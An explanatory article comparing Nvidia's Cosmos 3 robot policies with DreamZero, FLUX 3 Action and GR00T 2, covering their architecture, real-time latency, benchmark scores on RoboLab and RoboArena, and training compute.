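Earlier Cosmos releases used separate models for different tasks. Cosmos-Predict generated videos, Cosmos-Transfer turned inputs such as depth maps into realistic scenes, and Cosmos Reason interpreted images and video. According to Nvidia, the later Cosmos 3 combines these abilities in one model. Its first part is a vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction, and its second is a diffusion model that generates video, sound and actions and can draw on what the first part has computed.

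Nvidia released the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano and the 64-billion-parameter Super on 31 May 2026. A four-billion-parameter version, Edge, followed on 20 July. Nvidia also trained Nano and Edge to control a robot, using DROID recordings of a Franka Panda arm. Unlike Cosmos Policy, the Cosmos 3 models are licensed for commercial use.

In the technical report *Cosmos 3* (2026), the Nano policy receives the arm's current joint positions and images from three cameras, arranged as one large picture. In four denoising steps, it generates 32 movement commands together with video of what the cameras should see. The arm carries out 15 commands per second, so each set of 32 covers 2.13 seconds.

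This design keeps Cosmos Policy's central idea of generating movements and future images together. Nvidia also trained Cosmos 3 to infer actions from video and to predict images from actions, much as it trained Cosmos Policy on world model samples. But the new policy predicts a video of the whole movement instead of one moment at the end. A safety check could therefore look for collisions along the way, although Nvidia normally skips decoding the video to save time.

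Cosmos 3 drops latent frame injection. Instead, small layers convert each robot's actions into a form the main network can process, and others convert the results back. Each kind of robot has its own layers, but all share the same main network. Nvidia also no longer needs to copy the action numbers to increase their weight in training. Instead, it multiplies the action error by ten during the stage in which the model first learns actions.

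The DROID policies also have no value output, so they can't run Cosmos Policy's search without another way to score the predicted futures. The Nano policy still has no memory of earlier images. Nvidia acknowledges that every new kind of robot still needs its own training run.

That run may at least be shorter. On LIBERO's Long suite, Cosmos 3 Nano reached 97.4% after 2,000 weight updates, while Cosmos Policy reached 97.6% after 40,000. The reduction in computation is less than twentyfold, because Nano has eight times as many parameters. The batches may also differ in size.

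Training a policy for many tasks and places still takes a lot of computing. Nvidia trained the Edge policy on 76,000 DROID recordings, using 256 GB200 processors for about 68 hours. That is roughly 17,400 processor hours, compared with 384 on older processors for Cosmos Policy's four ALOHA tasks.

### What 15 Hz means

Nvidia says that the Edge policy controls an arm in real time at 15 Hz on a Jetson Thor, a computer that fits on the robot. This means that the arm carries out 15 movement commands each second. But the network needs 1.53 seconds to generate each chunk of commands, so it can respond to new images at most about once every 1.5 seconds.

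A chunk of 32 commands covers 2.13 seconds of movement, so the next chunk can be ready before the arm finishes. But Nvidia's example program carries out only the first 16 commands, which last 1.07 seconds, before it requests a new chunk. The arm would therefore have to wait even if the computer generated the next chunk during the movement. To move continuously, the arm must carry out at least 23 commands from each chunk.

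The result also depends on the computer. In NVIDIA's model card for the policy, *Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID* (2026), only the fastest of four Jetson versions stays within the 2.13-second limit. The second fastest takes 2.21 seconds and the slowest takes 5.20. NVIDIA also warns developers not to treat the model's outputs as safety-certified decisions, and calls for external constraints and a safety analysis before the model is used to control a robot.

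Edge runs on the robot itself instead of on a data-centre processor, but it reacts no faster than Cosmos Policy.

### DreamZero and FLUX 3 Action

Like Cosmos Policy, DreamZero generates video and actions together, but it uses a much larger video model, Wan2.1 with 14 billion parameters. It also removes one of Cosmos Policy's limits. According to Zhang and colleagues, DreamZero generates the future piece by piece and uses earlier context, so an object that an arm now hides can still affect the next movement.

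DreamZero saves time by removing only part of the noise from the video and by computing while the robot moves. The Decoder reports that it makes about seven predictions per second, compared with about 50 for traditional robot controllers. Nvidia claims that DreamZero's approach can learn from more varied recordings than a vision-language-action (VLA) model can use, and that it adapts to new robots with few demonstrations.

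Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) introduced a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, on 22 September. It also generates video and actions together, in chunks of 2.13 seconds. Black Forest Labs adapted it from FLUX 3, which had learned from video, images and sound. Like Cosmos Policy, it was then trained for a particular robot, but it also went through a separate stage of joint video and action training.

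Most of the changes in FLUX 3 Action are meant to make it faster. Cosmos 3 uses a technique called guidance, which runs the network twice per denoising step, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. Black Forest Labs trained one version of FLUX 3 Action to produce the guided result without the extra run. Another version needs only one denoising step.

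Black Forest Labs has also combined its policy with large reasoning models that plan the task, and reports that fast control gives such combinations up to 54% more success per dollar. This planning differs from Cosmos Policy's search, which compares movements for the next two seconds.

### Scores on RoboLab

Nvidia's simulated benchmark RoboLab has 120 tasks for policies trained on DROID. Each task has a vague, a default and a specific instruction to test whether the policy depends on exact wording. Neither Nvidia's nor Black Forest Labs' comparison includes a score for Cosmos Policy, and Nvidia released no DROID weights for it, so the results can't show whether the later models are better than Cosmos Policy.

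The table gives success rates in percent, as Nvidia and Black Forest Labs report them.

| Policy | Parameters | Vague | Default | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, without the extra guidance run | 7 billion | – | 42.2 | – |
| FLUX 3 Action, one step | 7 billion | – | 38.3 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 16 billion | 20.6 | 36.8 | 39.7 |
| π0.5 (VLA) | 3.3 billion | 15.2 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| DreamZero | 14 billion | 14.9 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
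| Cosmos 3 Edge | 4 billion | – | 22.9 | – |

Nvidia ran ten trials per task, which gives Nano's default score a standard error of about 1.4 points. Nano's lead over π0.5 and the better FLUX 3 Action version's lead over Nano are both clear, but the one-step version's 1.5-point lead over Nano could be due to chance. Even the best policy fails at more than half of the tasks.

An additional stage of training helps explain Nano's lead. This stage added actions from robots, cars, cameras and people, along with more videos of physical tasks. Nvidia trained a second policy in the same way, but started from an earlier version of Nano that had not been through this stage. It scored 28.1%, almost the same as π0.5, while the policy that started from the later version scored 36.8%. The gain must come from the additional stage because both policies have the same architecture, although Nvidia calls it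 clear evidence that the architecture is responsible. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the action data from that of the additional videos.

This fits the mixed evidence on LIBERO-Plus. A large video model adapted to DROID without that stage did no better than a much smaller VLA trained on robot data. Cosmos Policy was also trained on general video and then directly on demonstrations from its target robot, so it might benefit from such a stage too.

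RoboLab's ranking doesn't fully match results on real robots. In RoboArena, people with DROID robots compare two policies without knowing which is which, and the organisers combine their judgements into a rating for each policy. On 30 May, DreamZero had 1,732 points and π0.5 had 1,555, the reverse of their order on RoboLab. Cosmos 3 Nano was first with 1,870 and the next policy had 1,785, but Nano's first place was far from certain because its rating had a standard deviation of 122 points after only 20 comparisons.

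### Faster, but for how long a movement?

A chunk that covers more movement can take longer to generate without making the robot wait. Black Forest Labs therefore divides the time needed to compute a chunk by the seconds of movement it covers. If the result is below 1, the computer can keep up with the arm by generating the next chunk while the arm carries out the current one.

| Policy | Hardware | Movement per chunk (s) | Computing per chunk (s) | Computing per second of movement (s) |
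|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, planning | Eight H100s | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.45 |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | Jetson Thor | 2.13 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Cosmos Policy, direct | One H100 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | One B200 | 2.13 | 0.32 | 0.150 |
| FLUX 3 Action, without the extra guidance run | One B200 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| π0.5 | One B200 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.032 |
| FLUX 3 Action, one step | One B200 | 2.13 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

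Black Forest Labs measured the B200 results. The B200 is a newer processor than the H100, so part of the gap to Cosmos Policy comes from the hardware.

By this measure, the one-step version of FLUX 3 Action is about twice as fast as π0.5, but only because its chunks are twice as long. Both models need about 0.03 seconds per chunk, and Black Forest Labs notes that the advantage doesn't apply to the time per prediction. If a robot carried out only one second of each chunk so that it could react sooner, the two would be about equally fast.

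For a robot like ALOHA, an inference time of 0.03 or even 0.1 seconds would nearly eliminate the pause between chunks and make short chunks practical, so the robot could look several times while pulling the slider. World action models are therefore not inherently too slow for this, at least on a data-centre processor.

### Does GR00T 2 belong to the same line?

Nvidia's GR00T models for robots used to be VLAs, and GR00T N1.6 scored 7.2% on RoboLab. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), an Nvidia announcement from 9 November, describes the new GR00T 2 as a world action model built on Cosmos, so it belongs to the same broad line as Cosmos Policy. The announcement doesn't specify which Cosmos model GR00T 2 uses or how it represents actions, so there is no sign that it shares Cosmos Policy's latent frame injection, value output or planning.

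GR00T 2 does address the need for new demonstrations. Its training data include 100,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view. Nvidia reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations. Its average success rate was 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Cosmos Policy had 15 to 80 demonstrations for each ALOHA task, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

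Docca places GR00T 2 among the top three models on RoboLab and three other benchmarks but gives no scores or computing times. The same announcement mentions RoboTTT, a separate Nvidia model that addresses the lack of memory. Nvidia says RoboTTT can use about a thousand times as much past visual and movement information as other leading policies without responding more slowly.
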